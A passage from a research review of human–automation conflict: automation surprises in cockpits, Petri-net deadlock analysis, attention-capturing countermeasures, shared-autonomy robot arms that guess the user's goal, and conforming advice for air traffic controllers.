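Complacency is a rival explanation for missed messages, but De Boer and Dekker think their survey is evidence against it. The pilots blamed too much trust or complacency for only 38 of 180 surprises, and 59% said the event had not changed their trust in the system. But people are poor judges of their own complacency, and pilots can't report surprises they never discovered.

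Most automation surprises end harmlessly. *Automation surprise* reports that 200 Dutch airline pilots surveyed experienced an average of three a year each, and that fewer than 10% of cases put the aircraft into an undesired state. In a simulator study of highly automated cockpits, Nikolic and Sarter (2005), in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, found that pilots generally completed the flight successfully but rarely diagnosed what had gone wrong, because they lacked the knowledge and time.

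### A conflict drawn as a deadlock

Designers can look for some of these conflicts before anyone uses the system. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais use a Petri net, a diagram of a system's possible states and the permitted transitions between them. A token marks each current state. A transition can fire only if every state leading into it has a token and its triggering event occurs. When it fires, it removes those tokens and places new ones in the states that follow.

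A small net with two tokens can represent the conflict over the robot. One token shows what the robot is doing, and the other shows what the operator believes it is doing. Each token can be in "searching" or "returning". A shared transition can occur only when both tokens are in "searching", and it moves both to "returning". The low-battery procedure is a separate transition that requires and moves only the robot's token.

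| Moment | Robot's token | Operator's token | Can the shared transition fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the battery event | Searching | Searching | Yes, both tokens are in place |
| After the shared transition | Returning | Returning | It has already fired, and the tokens agree |
| After the robot changes alone | Returning | Searching | No, the robot's token has moved |

In the last row the net is in deadlock. The shared transition can never fire because nothing in this net returns the robot's token to "searching", so the operator's token cannot move either. Software can find a transition that will never fire without any information about what the labels mean. To find the conflict by comparing the labels, it would need a list of every combination of states that counts as a disagreement.

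The deadlock exists only in the diagram, because a real operator can still glance at the battery and work out what has happened. The net also represents a message the system never sent in the same way as one the operator missed, since the operator's token stays where it is in both cases.

Pizziol and colleagues apply the method to an incident with an experimental unmanned helicopter in July 2011. The helicopter was flying itself towards its first waypoint when rain began, and a safety pilot took over. While flying by hand, the pilot happened to pass over the waypoint, so the software moved on to the next phase of the mission. When the rain stopped and the helicopter resumed automatic flight, it headed for the second waypoint. The team expected it to head for the first, and began to panic.

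About a dozen other people were helping with the test, and none of them correctly interpreted what the helicopter was doing. They were probably not all staring at one display. Evidently, a change of state that nobody knows about can surprise people even when their attention has not narrowed.

Mercier and colleagues use a different Petri net to show who may take control from whom. In the robot experiment, both the operator and the robot could take the steering at any time, and neither was guaranteed to keep it. The net shows that they could go on taking it from each other indefinitely.

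In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tested whether deadlocks in a diagram predict trouble for real people. They designed an autopilot and found three transitions in its Petri net that could become impossible, then created those three situations in a flight simulator for ten light-aircraft pilots. The pilots knew they would face unusual events, had learned to explain the autopilot's logic from memory, and had practised recovering from all three situations.

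| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of levelling off, because the aircraft was near its speed limit | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, while the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection warning | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off instead of descending, because the speed rule called for a climb but the target altitude was lower | 9 | 8 | 1 |

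In the first situation, another aircraft was 600 feet above, and the pilots were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. In the second, they were close to their target altitude and watching the altimeter, so they saw the reading continue to rise. In the third, nearly all of them noticed something was wrong, but only one said he had understood the problem. The others thought the autopilot had failed.

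The third result is hard to explain by attention alone, because these pilots had noticed the unexpected behaviour and had recently learned the rule behind it. The pilots met the situations in a fixed order and at different stages of the flight, so the experiment can't separate the effects of each design flaw from those of workload. But the Petri net had identified all three situations in the same way, and they turned out to be very different for the pilots. The method can show designers where to look for conflicts, though Pizziol and colleagues don't guarantee that it will find them all.

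They propose either removing the transition that the automation makes alone, so that the user and the automation change state together, or informing the user about it. Removing it is more reliable but not always possible. For example, an autopilot that can't fly the aircraft beyond its speed limit has to disconnect at that limit, whether or not the pilot agrees. Informing the user works only if the user notices and understands the message, and many of the robot's operators didn't.

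### Taking away the display

Adding another warning may not help people who miss the first because they are concentrating on something else. In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron tried briefly removing the display that held the person's attention and putting a message in its place. They call this a cognitive countermeasure.

Researchers tested the countermeasure in December 2002 on pilots in a flight simulator trying to land at an airfield hidden by bad weather. The safe choice was to fly to another airport nearby. The conflict was between the pilots' goal and the weather, with no automation opposing them. All seven pilots who flew without the countermeasure kept trying to land. Four crashed, and three landed through a chance gap in the fog.

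For another 12 pilots, an experimenter blanked the navigation instrument they were using, showed short messages there, and then displayed an explanation on the central screen. Nine turned back. Two of the other three said they had knowingly carried on to test the simulator. The third, who had circled the airfield five times, had not noticed the countermeasure.

The wording of the message also affected the result. Pilots ignored "Don't land", which they took for a simulator fault, but responded at once to "Fly back to Blagnac", which named the other airport. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much removing the instrument contributed on its own.

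In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tested the method on the conflict with the ground robot, randomly assigning 23 people to two groups. When the battery event occurred, 11 of them lost the video for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then appeared in its place for three seconds and stayed over the restored video for another three. The other 12 saw only the usual changes on the screen.

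Eight of the 12 people without the countermeasure persisted, compared with one of the 11 who received it. If the countermeasure had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one trial in a hundred. When the video disappeared, nine of the 11 looked at another part of the screen within a second, five of them at the battery display. All 11 said they had noticed the battery failure and understood the robot's behaviour.

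This is the strongest evidence that missing information kept the fight going, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much beforehand. But the countermeasure also stopped the robot, which gave operators a break from steering, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the blank screen, the message and the break. A message over the video might have worked just as well.

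Almost everyone gave up the target once they knew about the battery, so for most operators the conflict was over facts rather than goals. Dehais and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a clash between the operator's goal of reading the target and the robot's goal of returning to base. The one operator who persisted knew about the battery but judged that it had enough power left. Changing the display was unlikely to settle that disagreement about risk.

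Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020, *Red Alert*) later tested a gentler method on air traffic controllers. Whenever an alert warned that two aircraft were too close, the whole screen turned orange-red for 0.3 seconds, with everything on it still visible. Twenty-two experienced controllers completed one demanding simulation with the flash and another without it, and were not told what the flash was for. They detected 69.4% of the alerts with the flash and 57.9% without it, and their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds. Their performance on their main task, guiding aircraft, did not decline significantly.

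Only half of the controllers understood the flash, and they detected 91.7% of the alerts that came with it. The others detected 47.0%, and the flash did not help them. Saint-Lot and colleagues conclude that controllers need training. This is plausible, but controllers who were already good at spotting alerts would have had more chances to connect them with the flash, so better detection may also have led to understanding. The experiment supports using a brief visual interruption to draw attention, but it did not involve a fight for control, so it does not replicate the robot result.

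Interruptions can also harm the work they interrupt. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compares several alert designs and reports that two intrusive ones impaired controllers' performance on their main task, while a simpler animated box caught their attention without doing so. Saint-Lot and colleagues cite earlier evidence that removing information makes people respond to an alarm faster but take longer to resume what they were doing. In 2011, Dehais and colleagues recommended that designers remove information only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed to draw the user's attention to a serious danger.

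The system would also have to recognise the right moment. In the robot trial, the countermeasure accompanied a battery failure that the experimenters had triggered. Tessier and Dehais hope to detect tunnelling automatically, but both of their example scores were already high while the operators were properly steering towards the target. A system that relied on such a score alone could blank the video when the operator needed it and nothing was wrong. Half of the controllers took the flash for a malfunction or a deliberate distraction, so a display that vanished without good reason could easily cause another automation surprise.

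## Assistance that acts on a guess about the user's goal

The ground robot that kept driving home followed a fixed rule, and its operators could have found the reason on their screens. Other robots act on an estimate of what the user wants, and the user often can't see that estimate. For example, a person with a disability may control a robot arm with a joystick. The arm can move in six or more ways but the joystick in only two or three, so bringing the gripper to a cup is slow and tiring. Assistance software estimates which object the user is reaching for and helps steer the arm towards it. When the estimate is wrong, the software pulls the arm away from the object the user wants.

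Roboticists call this shared autonomy. In this report's terms, it is shared control with adaptive automation, because the software changes both its target and its share of the control without the user asking.

### From joystick to movement

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, describe a typical version. A camera on the robot's wrist finds the objects on a table, and these become the list of possible targets. For each one, the software computes the command that would move the gripper straight towards it, then calculates a confidence score:

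confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × e^(−distance)

With the joystick fully tilted, agreement runs from 1, when the user is steering straight at the object, to −1, when they are steering directly away. The second term grows as the gripper gets closer. The software takes the object with the highest score as the target and blends its own command with the user's:

u = (1 − α) × uh + α × ur

Here uh is the user's command, ur is the robot's, and u is the command the arm carries out. The robot's share, α, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the robot's confidence in its guess about the goal. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) named this method policy blending and showed that it covers many older kinds of assistance. For instance, when a robot takes over near the object, α jumps from 0 to 1.

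Suppose a cup stands to the left of the gripper and a bottle to the right. The user wants the cup and commands −1, full speed left. The software wrongly infers that the user wants the bottle and commands +1, full speed right. If the software's command has a weight of α = 0.3 in the blend, the arm moves left at 0.4 of full speed. At α = 0.5 it stops, and at α = 0.7 it moves right at 0.4 of full speed, away from the cup. The user can't push harder, as a driver could with a steering wheel, because the joystick is already at its limit.

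Dragan and Srinivasa proved that under blending the user can always find a command that moves the arm, except in a few contrived cases, such as a robot whose commands always exactly cancel the user's. At α = 0.5, the user could free the arm by pushing the joystick forwards. But the proof rules out only a permanent standstill, and at α = 0.7 the arm is moving towards the bottle.

### How long a wrong guess lasts

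Many systems keep a running probability for each target and update it with every joystick input. Suppose the only targets are a bottle and a cup, and the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the bottle when the user starts reaching for the cup. If a push to the left is twice as likely from someone who wants the cup as from someone who wants the bottle, each such push halves the odds for the bottle. The odds are even after three pushes and favour the cup by 2 to 1 after four.

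In the meantime, the arm's movement depends on how the software turns these odds into α. One rule sets α equal to the probability of the most likely target. Another uses the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is how *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) measures confidence. The last column of the table uses the first rule but caps α at 0.4, so the user always supplies at least 60% of the command. Positive speeds are towards the bottle, and the software keeps the bottle as its target while the odds are even.

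| Pushes to the left so far | Odds, bottle to cup | Arm speed if α is the probability | Arm speed if α is the gap | Arm speed with α capped at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 1 | +0.78 | +0.56 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Blending by confidence gives the user least influence when the software is most confident, even if its guess is wrong. Under the simple rule, the arm doesn't move towards the cup until the fourth push. Under the gap rule, it turns towards the cup after the second push. With the cap, it moves towards the cup from the start, though slowly.

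A minimum share for the user guarantees this only if it is high enough. When both commands are equally large, the user needs more than half. If the user pushes the joystick only halfway while the robot gives a full command, the user needs more than two thirds. A minimum this high weakens the help when the robot's guess is right, because the user's unsteady input still makes up most of the command.

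The error can also reinforce itself. In Belsare and colleagues' formula, confidence that the user wants an object grows as the gripper approaches it, whether the user or the software moved the gripper. When the software moves the arm towards the bottle, its confidence that the user wants the bottle therefore increases.

Users who change their minds have a similar problem. Aronson and Short (2024) point out in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* that the evidence accumulates, so undoing it takes effort in proportion to the effort already spent. After 20 pushes towards the bottle, each doubling the odds that it is the goal, the user needs 20 pushes towards the cup just to make the odds even.

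Aronson and Short propose letting old evidence fade. If the software keeps 80% of the accumulated evidence at each step before adding the new input, the odds can never exceed five doublings, or 32 to 1, and four contrary pushes in a row are always enough to reverse them. But a few clumsy pushes can also reverse a correct estimate. The 2026 guidance-field system has a weight for setting this balance between stability and responsiveness.

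### When people welcomed strong help

Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to guide a robot by moving their own arms in front of a sensor. Two objects stood on a table, and the target was always the farther one. In half of the tasks, the software had the correct target. In the others, it treated the nearer object as the target until the student had clearly reached past it. "Timid" assistance never took full control, while "aggressive" assistance did so as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

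A wrong guess added 30.1 seconds in tasks that took about 28 seconds on average. Timid help was significantly faster when the guess was wrong. But when the guess was right and the object was hard to reach, aggressive help was faster for every student, and they all preferred it. When the guess was right and the task was easy, the two kinds of help took about the same time, and students were split on which they preferred. Some chose timid help because they felt more in control.

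Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the software is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. Their experiment had only eight students and two objects, so the figure does not describe robots in general. The effect of difficulty is more useful to know because it may explain why earlier studies disagreed. People liked full autonomy for a complicated planning problem in a simulator. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) cites a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with manual control, although it took more effort.

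In 2025 Belsare and colleagues tested what happens when the user's target is missing from the software's list. Eighteen people had to grasp an object behind two others. They did this in three ways: by hand, with software that had only the two front objects on its list, and with software that detected all the objects through the camera. Both kinds of assistance used the same blending rule. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

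| Rating | By hand | Target missing from the list | Target found by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the robot | 2.06 | 1.83 | 5.16 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| Frustration | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |
| Feeling of control | 5.78 | 4.06 | 4.67 |

The differences in feeling of control were not statistically significant, but the other differences were large. With the incomplete list, the arm swung between the two objects on it while the user tried to push past them. "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" one participant said. Nobody preferred this version, and it took significantly more time and effort than the one with the camera.

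Belsare and colleagues say users could overcome the arm because α was capped at 0.8. But if the user and the robot gave equal and opposite commands, a cap that high would not be enough for the user to reverse the arm. Users probably succeeded because pushing away from an object also lowers its agreement score, which lowers α, and because the robot didn't oppose sideways pushes.

The same participants also stocked a shelf with drinks. In that task, both kinds of assistance were faster than manual control and needed less joystick input. Participants rated the robot's helpfulness at 6.11 with the camera and 2.17 under manual control. Even so, three of the 18 preferred manual control in every task.

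Those three may have been protecting their sense of agency, which speed doesn't measure. This is the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. Collier and colleagues studied it with 24 people who guided an arm to an object at different values of α. The software always had the right target. As α rose, the gripper took shorter paths, but people agreed less that, for example, the arm moved as if it was obeying their will. So people can feel that they are losing control even when the machine has the same goal as they do.

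The participants then set α themselves with a dial. Its average was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20.3%, and at 0 in 4.7%. The dial started at 0.5, and participants didn't move it during the task in two thirds of trials, so the cluster around 0.5 is weak evidence of a preference. The trials near full assistance (α = 1) are stronger evidence, because participants had to turn the dial to get there. They may have minded full assistance less than one would expect because the arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, and they still controlled its speed.

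### How users adapt to the assistance

Software that estimates a target from joystick inputs needs a model of how people steer when they want each object. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, found that people steer an assisted robot differently from an unassisted one, although designers usually assume they steer both the same way.

In the first experiment, 24 people used arrow keys to move a fast, spiked ball around a screen and pop bubbles. Players had full control in one game and half the control in another. In a third, the software moved the ball, and the keys only influenced its estimate of which bubble the player wanted. Players popped more bubbles the more help they had, but they also pressed the keys differently. One player described pressing keys at random with full control, compared with ten when the software moved the ball. Eighteen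 described following the software's lead in that game. The recorded key presses also showed that players changed direction least often in that game.

This undermines the cup-and-bottle calculation. The software halved the odds for the bottle at each push on the assumption that people who want the cup are twice as likely to push left. If a player presses the same key whatever they want, the presses give no information about the goal, yet four of them would still reverse the odds. Users can also mislead the software by correcting for its assistance. If the arm drifts right and the user pushes left just to hold it still, the software counts the push as evidence that the user wants something on the left.

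Stronger assistance can make the user's goal harder to predict. Dragan and Srinivasa ran their prediction methods on the students' recorded movements and found that the methods identified the target significantly less often under aggressive assistance. They attribute this to students moving less precisely when the robot was doing more of the work.

The second experiment by Aronson and Short shows that people can also adapt to overcome bad assistance. They set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. The assistance had three false targets, arranged in a triangle around the cups. With control split equally between person and assistance, the 30 participants grasped a cup in 42 of their first 120 attempts. The 16 who had struggled most then got 80% of the control and a slower arm, and they succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Everyone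 succeeded at least once. The experiment had no condition without assistance, so it can't show how much the false targets reduced their success.

Several participants said they had looked for a position where the arm would hover steadily over a cup before they lowered it. Aronson and Short's mathematical analysis explains why such positions exist. If the software has full control and moves the arm toward its estimated targets in proportion to their probabilities, the arm always ends up in the area between them, which here is the triangle. The user can't drive the arm out of that area, and can stop it anywhere inside, but only by adjusting the probabilities until the pulls toward the targets balance. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through its cruise control. A user whose target lies outside the triangle can no longer influence whether the arm can reach it.

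### Holding back until the guess is safer

The simplest remedy is for the software to take little control until it has good evidence of the user's goal. The timid assistance in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment did this. It limited the harm of wrong guesses but was slower on hard tasks when the guess was right.

Other designs offer strong help but withdraw it when a conflict appears. In *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015), people control a robot through brain signals. The system gives the user a larger share of control when their command differs greatly from the robot's, so that they can break away from its guidance. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes checking whether any known target explains the user's input well and giving the robot little influence if none does.

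That check addresses a weakness of ordinary probabilities, which must add up to 1. If the software's only options are the bottle and the bowl, one of them must get at least 50%, even when the user is plainly heading for neither. A system that could output "none of these" should have done much better with the object hidden behind the other two.

### Showing the guess or asking about it

In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa report that some students in their study stopped trusting aggressive help after it had been wrong, and that users could not tell from the robot's motion whether it had inferred the right target. Displaying the inferred target would let users check.

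In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to try four displays that conveyed a robot arm's guess about the user's target. They did not change the software that controlled the arm. One display drew a box around the inferred target on a screen, and another boxed every candidate and gave its probability. The other two conveyed similar information by voice. Compared with no display, all four significantly increased the share of time in which the software had the right target and reduced how often it switched targets. None was significantly better than the others on either measure.

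Belsare and colleagues interpret the drop in switches as fewer corrections by the user. But they counted changes in the software's estimate, which shows that the estimate matched the user's goal sooner but doesn't measure effort at the joystick. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) did measure joystick input in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, and found that ten people used less of it to guide a robot arm to a target when a screen showed the software's probabilities. In an online study, 25 other people were more willing to let the robot continue by itself when they could see the probabilities.

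The display people preferred depended on the task. For stocking a shelf, 13 of the 25 participants in the 2026 study liked the display with all the probabilities best. For sorting rubbish on a cluttered table, only four did, and 12 preferred the single box. The single box was the only display that significantly increased trust, and it did so only in the sorting task, where trust rose from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7.

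A display changes how people steer, so the software has to interpret their inputs differently. Someone who sees that the robot is heading for the right fork may let go. Hoegerman and colleagues changed the inference rule to predict little input from users when the displayed estimate is right and more when it is wrong, so letting go counts as agreement. In another study, with people operating a real robot arm, combining the display with the new rule worked better than using the display or the original rule alone. But the new rule has the same weakness as a steering system that responds to a loose grip, because a tired or distracted user may let go without agreeing.

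The software can also suggest a movement and let the user decide whether to make it. *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024) describes a trial in which people with limited arm movement saw such suggestions as arrows. All of them completed the tasks, and most rated the method positively. They preferred a level of automation between automatic and manual control. However, learning to use the display glasses and the control method was mentally taxing. Deciding on each suggestion also takes some attention, as it did for the students who had to press a button for help with tracking.

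The views of these participants deserve extra weight because they come from people who resemble the robots' intended users. Most of the other experiments used students or members of the public, and Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently.

### Letting the robot disagree

The remedies so far assume that the user has chosen the right target. Game-theoretic methods treat the person and the robot as two players, each with its own objective, and calculate how much control each should have. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of these methods. The experiments it lists mostly involve a person and a robot physically moving something together, where the person's push has an effect whatever the software calculates.

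A user's joystick input does not move the robot directly, because the software decides what the robot does. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* that software built only to maximise performance would therefore ignore the user and always go for the target it rated best. They added a penalty for every step in which the robot appears to pursue a different target from the user's. The software also estimates how adaptable the user is, meaning how likely they are to switch to the robot's target when they see where it is heading.

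Suppose the bottle the robot favours is worth 10 points more than the one the user has chosen, perhaps because the user's is too heavy to lift safely, and each step of disagreement subtracts 1 point. A user with a 50% chance of switching at each step will disagree for two steps on average, so the robot does better to persist. With a 5% chance, the average is 20 steps, and the robot does better to give way. The software isn't given the user's chance of switching at the start, and estimates it from how they respond.

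In an experiment with 51 people clearing a table, this method significantly improved performance compared with a robot that always followed the user's preference, and trust in the robot stayed high. This is good evidence that a robot can sometimes press for a better option without alienating its user. The result depends on the robot being right about which option is better, which Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed. The estimate of adaptability also can't distinguish a user who switches because the robot's choice looks sensible from one who switches because they are tired of fighting it. Both produce the same joystick inputs, so the software would treat both as people it can lead.

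## Disagreements over advice and plans

A system and its user can disagree about what should be done, even when they are not physically competing for control of a wheel or robot arm. The system may recommend a course of action, or carry out a plan while the user watches and corrects it. In both cases, the user usually has a formal right to refuse.

An air traffic controller might see two aircraft on converging paths at the same height and want to slow one of them down. Advisory software recommends turning the other one left, and shows "accept" and "reject" buttons. Either plan would keep the aircraft apart, so the two plans serve the same goal and differ only in method.

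### When refusing changes little

The controller influences the decision only if a different judgement from them would change the outcome. A reject button doesn't guarantee that, because the software can shape their judgement or leave too little time for it.

A display can steer people before any software recommends a solution. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a doctoral dissertation on advice for air traffic controllers, describes an experiment in which nine trainees used two versions of a display for keeping aircraft apart. They solved more conflicts by changing speed when using the version that showed more about how the two aircraft's paths were related. They also understood this version better, so this shift in their solutions may have been an improvement. But a designer who leaves an option off a display can make it rare without forbidding it. In another of Westin's experiments,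 several professional controllers said they felt driven by the display and cut short their own assessment when they were busy.

Advice is also hard to evaluate when it comes without reasons. If the screen shows only a line turning left, the controller can't tell whether the software has detected a third aircraft or merely favours short routes. They can accept the turn on trust or reject it out of habit, but they can't properly compare it with their own plan. According to Matthews and colleagues, operators commonly resolve conflicts with automation by ignoring it and relying on their own judgement. They keep their authority but lose the benefit of any better information the system had.

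Software can also act before an objection takes effect. Westin tested two rules for advice that stayed on the screen for 15 seconds. Under one, the software acted only if the controller accepted the advice. Under the other, it acted when the time ran out unless the controller had rejected the advice. The rule made no detectable difference, because controllers answered after five or six seconds on average and seldom let the time run out. A veto period does little harm when it is much longer than the user needs. But if several countdowns were running at once, or the controller's attention had narrowed to one part of the screen, a plan could go ahead without the controller having read it.

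Even people who explicitly accept advice may not have thought much about it. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the recommendations in busy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, and they tended to answer faster when busy. Westin suggests that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully. They may also have welcomed help more when they had more to do. The busy and light scenarios contained different conflicts, so the quality of the advice could have differed too.

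### Replaying a controller's own solutions

Controllers have rejected several earlier attempts to automate this kind of decision. They may distrust automation in general, or they may dislike solutions that differ from their own. Westin uses the term "strategic conformance" for the match between a system's solution and the controller's own way of solving the problem.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers needed software that solved each problem exactly as a particular controller would. Instead of building it, they recorded controllers' solutions and later presented them as automated advice. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, including three trainees near the end of their training.

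In the first week, each controller worked through 16 two-minute scenarios by hand. The researchers made these by showing four traffic patterns in four rotations each, with renamed entry and exit points so that nobody would recognise the patterns. Every scenario contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, and the simulation ran at four times normal speed.

The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recordings into advice. In the fourth week, the same controllers handled 16 scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser. Eight of its recommendations replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other eight replayed a colleague's solution, which was workable but used a different aircraft, a different kind of instruction or a different direction. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though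 not necessarily in the best way.

| Measure | Controller's own earlier solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average rating | +0.234 | −0.234 |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions. This is good evidence that people judge advice partly by how closely it resembles what they would have done. A general distrust of automation can't explain the differences, because both kinds of advice were workable and seemed to come from the same software.

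Resemblance also doesn't explain everything, since the controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. One reason may be that people don't solve the same problem in the same way each time. Westin analysed the solutions that controllers had produced by hand and found that they were consistent in broad choices, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but varied in details, including whether to turn left or right and by how much. A replay could therefore have matched the recorded solution but not what the controller wanted about three weeks later.

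Some controllers may also have rejected advice because it came from a machine. Westin tested this by giving five experienced controllers some recommendations labeled as coming from a human adviser and others labeled as coming from automation. Their questionnaires showed a slight preference for the human, but their decisions in the simulator did not. Five people are too few to rule out a modest bias.

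### What a perfect match would cost

A system that always recommends what its user would have done cannot correct the user's mistakes. Suppose a controller's plan contains a dangerous oversight in four of every 100 conflicts. The system will recommend the flawed plan in all four, and this may make the controller more confident in it.

Suppose instead that the software also makes four mistakes, but in different conflicts from the controller. It would offer a sound alternative each time the controller was wrong. If the controller accepted these at the 56.6% rate from the experiment, they would avoid about two of their four mistakes. But if they accepted the software's four bad recommendations just as often, they would make about two new mistakes, leaving the total unchanged. Independent advice helps only if users can tell when it is better than their own plan, which is much harder when the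 software doesn't explain its advice. Westin's experiment doesn't show whether controllers can do this, because all the advice in it was workable.

Westin acknowledges the risk that people may accept and trust a conforming system regardless of how well it performs. One proposed remedy is for the system to match the user's reasoning instead of their answer. For example, if a controller cares most about disturbing as few aircraft as possible, the software could apply the same priority but search more thoroughly, and so find a better plan that the controller would still recognise as sensible. This seems preferable where there is an objective standard for a good solution. However, the software would have to infer the controller's priorities from their behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several sets of priorities.

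Tailoring advice to each person can also make teamwork harder. Air traffic controllers often work in pairs and hand tasks to each other, so they train to use similar methods. An adviser that reinforced each controller's habits would work against that training. Westin concludes that matching advice to experts' own methods may be most useful for gaining their acceptance when a new system is introduced. But if users trust a system because it copies them, their trust is little evidence of how good its advice will be once it stops.

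### Weighing the same evidence differently

In a theory published in July 2026, Matthews and colleagues propose that people see an AI system as either an advanced tool or a humanlike teammate, which may affect how they respond to disagreement with it. People who see a tool treat disagreement as a technical matter and look for the difference in data or method behind it, while those who see a teammate may take it as a failure of support.

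Matthews and colleagues analyse the technical kind of disagreement using the Brunswik Lens Model, which describes how people use observable cues to judge something they can't observe directly. The model separates how much a judge relies on each cue from how well that cue predicts the answer. Two judges with identical evidence can therefore still disagree.

Suppose a person and a program both screen emails for phishing, in which criminals pose as someone else to steal passwords or money. Each email gets a score from 0 to 10 for how suspicious the sender's address is, and another for how many language errors it contains. The person relies mainly on the errors and the program mainly on the address:

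person's judgement = 0.3 × address + 0.7 × errors

program's judgement = 0.7 × address + 0.3 × errors

Both block any email that scores above 5. The numbers are illustrative.

| Email | Address | Errors | Person's judgement | Program's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 3.8, allow | 6.2, block |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7.0, block | 7.0, block |
| C | 2 | 8 | 6.2, block | 3.8, allow |

The two judges agree about email B because both cues point the same way, so even a long run of such emails would never reveal that the judges weight the cues differently. They disagree about A and C, where the cues conflict.

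Averaging the weights as a compromise would not settle the dispute, because A and C would both score 5. Checking the weights against past emails would be better. If those emails supported weights of 0.6 for the address and 0.4 for errors, A would score 5.6 and C 4.4, so the program would be right about both. If they supported the person's weights, the person would be right. Showing each judge the other's weights would at least help them see what to check.

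### When disagreement becomes personal

People often reason with stories instead of weighted factors. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a parole board imagining a prisoner's life after release. In one account the prisoner returns to a supportive family and finds work, and in another they fall in with drug dealers they met in prison. The board can't average these accounts and has to decide which one the evidence supports better.

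Matthews and colleagues expect disagreements of this kind to become personal more easily, particularly when the AI speaks and explains itself like a colleague. The user may conclude that the AI has a low opinion of their work or is taking over a role that should be theirs. Good performance alone would then not restore trust, because the user would also have to believe that the AI is acting in good faith.

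The result of an experiment the same group published in 2024 fits this idea. Participants judged whether simulated city scenes contained a threat, and a robot partner disagreed with them most of the time. Some could question the robot through a scripted dialogue, and one group also heard its "inner speech", a spoken account of how it reached its conclusion. Others received only a single explanatory message or a statement of the robot's good intentions. Dialogue and inner speech both made the collaboration worse, although the researchers had expected them to increase trust and compromise.

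Matthews and colleagues suggest that the speech made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, whereas people in the other conditions could excuse it as an imperfect tool. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. People may instead have found the scripted justifications unconvincing. Inner speech has had positive effects in other studies, where the person and a physical robot were cooperating with little conflict.

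Humanlike design doesn't always make people more resistant to a system's advice. Matthews and colleagues cite an air traffic control simulation in which people were more likely to accept recommendations from artificial agents that seemed more human and held a lower rank. This suggests that a system's apparent rank matters as well as its resemblance to a person.

The technical half of the theory has more support. In a threat-detection task, Matthews and colleagues found that people were fairly rational in combining what they could see with reports from a human or AI partner, although they gave some reported cues too little weight. In a separate questionnaire on security robots, trust in a robot's physical measurements, such as those of chemical traces, was correlated with but distinct from trust in its psychological judgements, such as whether someone looked aggressive.

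The central claim is that whether people see an AI as a tool or a teammate determines what kind of conflict they have with it, but this is still a proposal. Matthews and colleagues say that researchers lack evidence on how seeing the system as humanlike affects reasoning and conflict, and that no standard questionnaire separates trust in its performance from trust in its intentions. The effect could also run the other way, since an AI that argues through stories might lead people to see it as humanlike. To test the theory, researchers would have to change how people see the same system while keeping its advice constant, then record how they explain and resolve their disagreements with it.

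### Correcting language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses the kind of AI behind chatbots to carry out a task by taking actions, such as clicking through a website or editing files. The user describes the goal in words and often leaves part of it out.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a web agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten. They could pause the agent, act themselves and hand control back. On average, they performed 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves in the shared tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in the tasks they chose.

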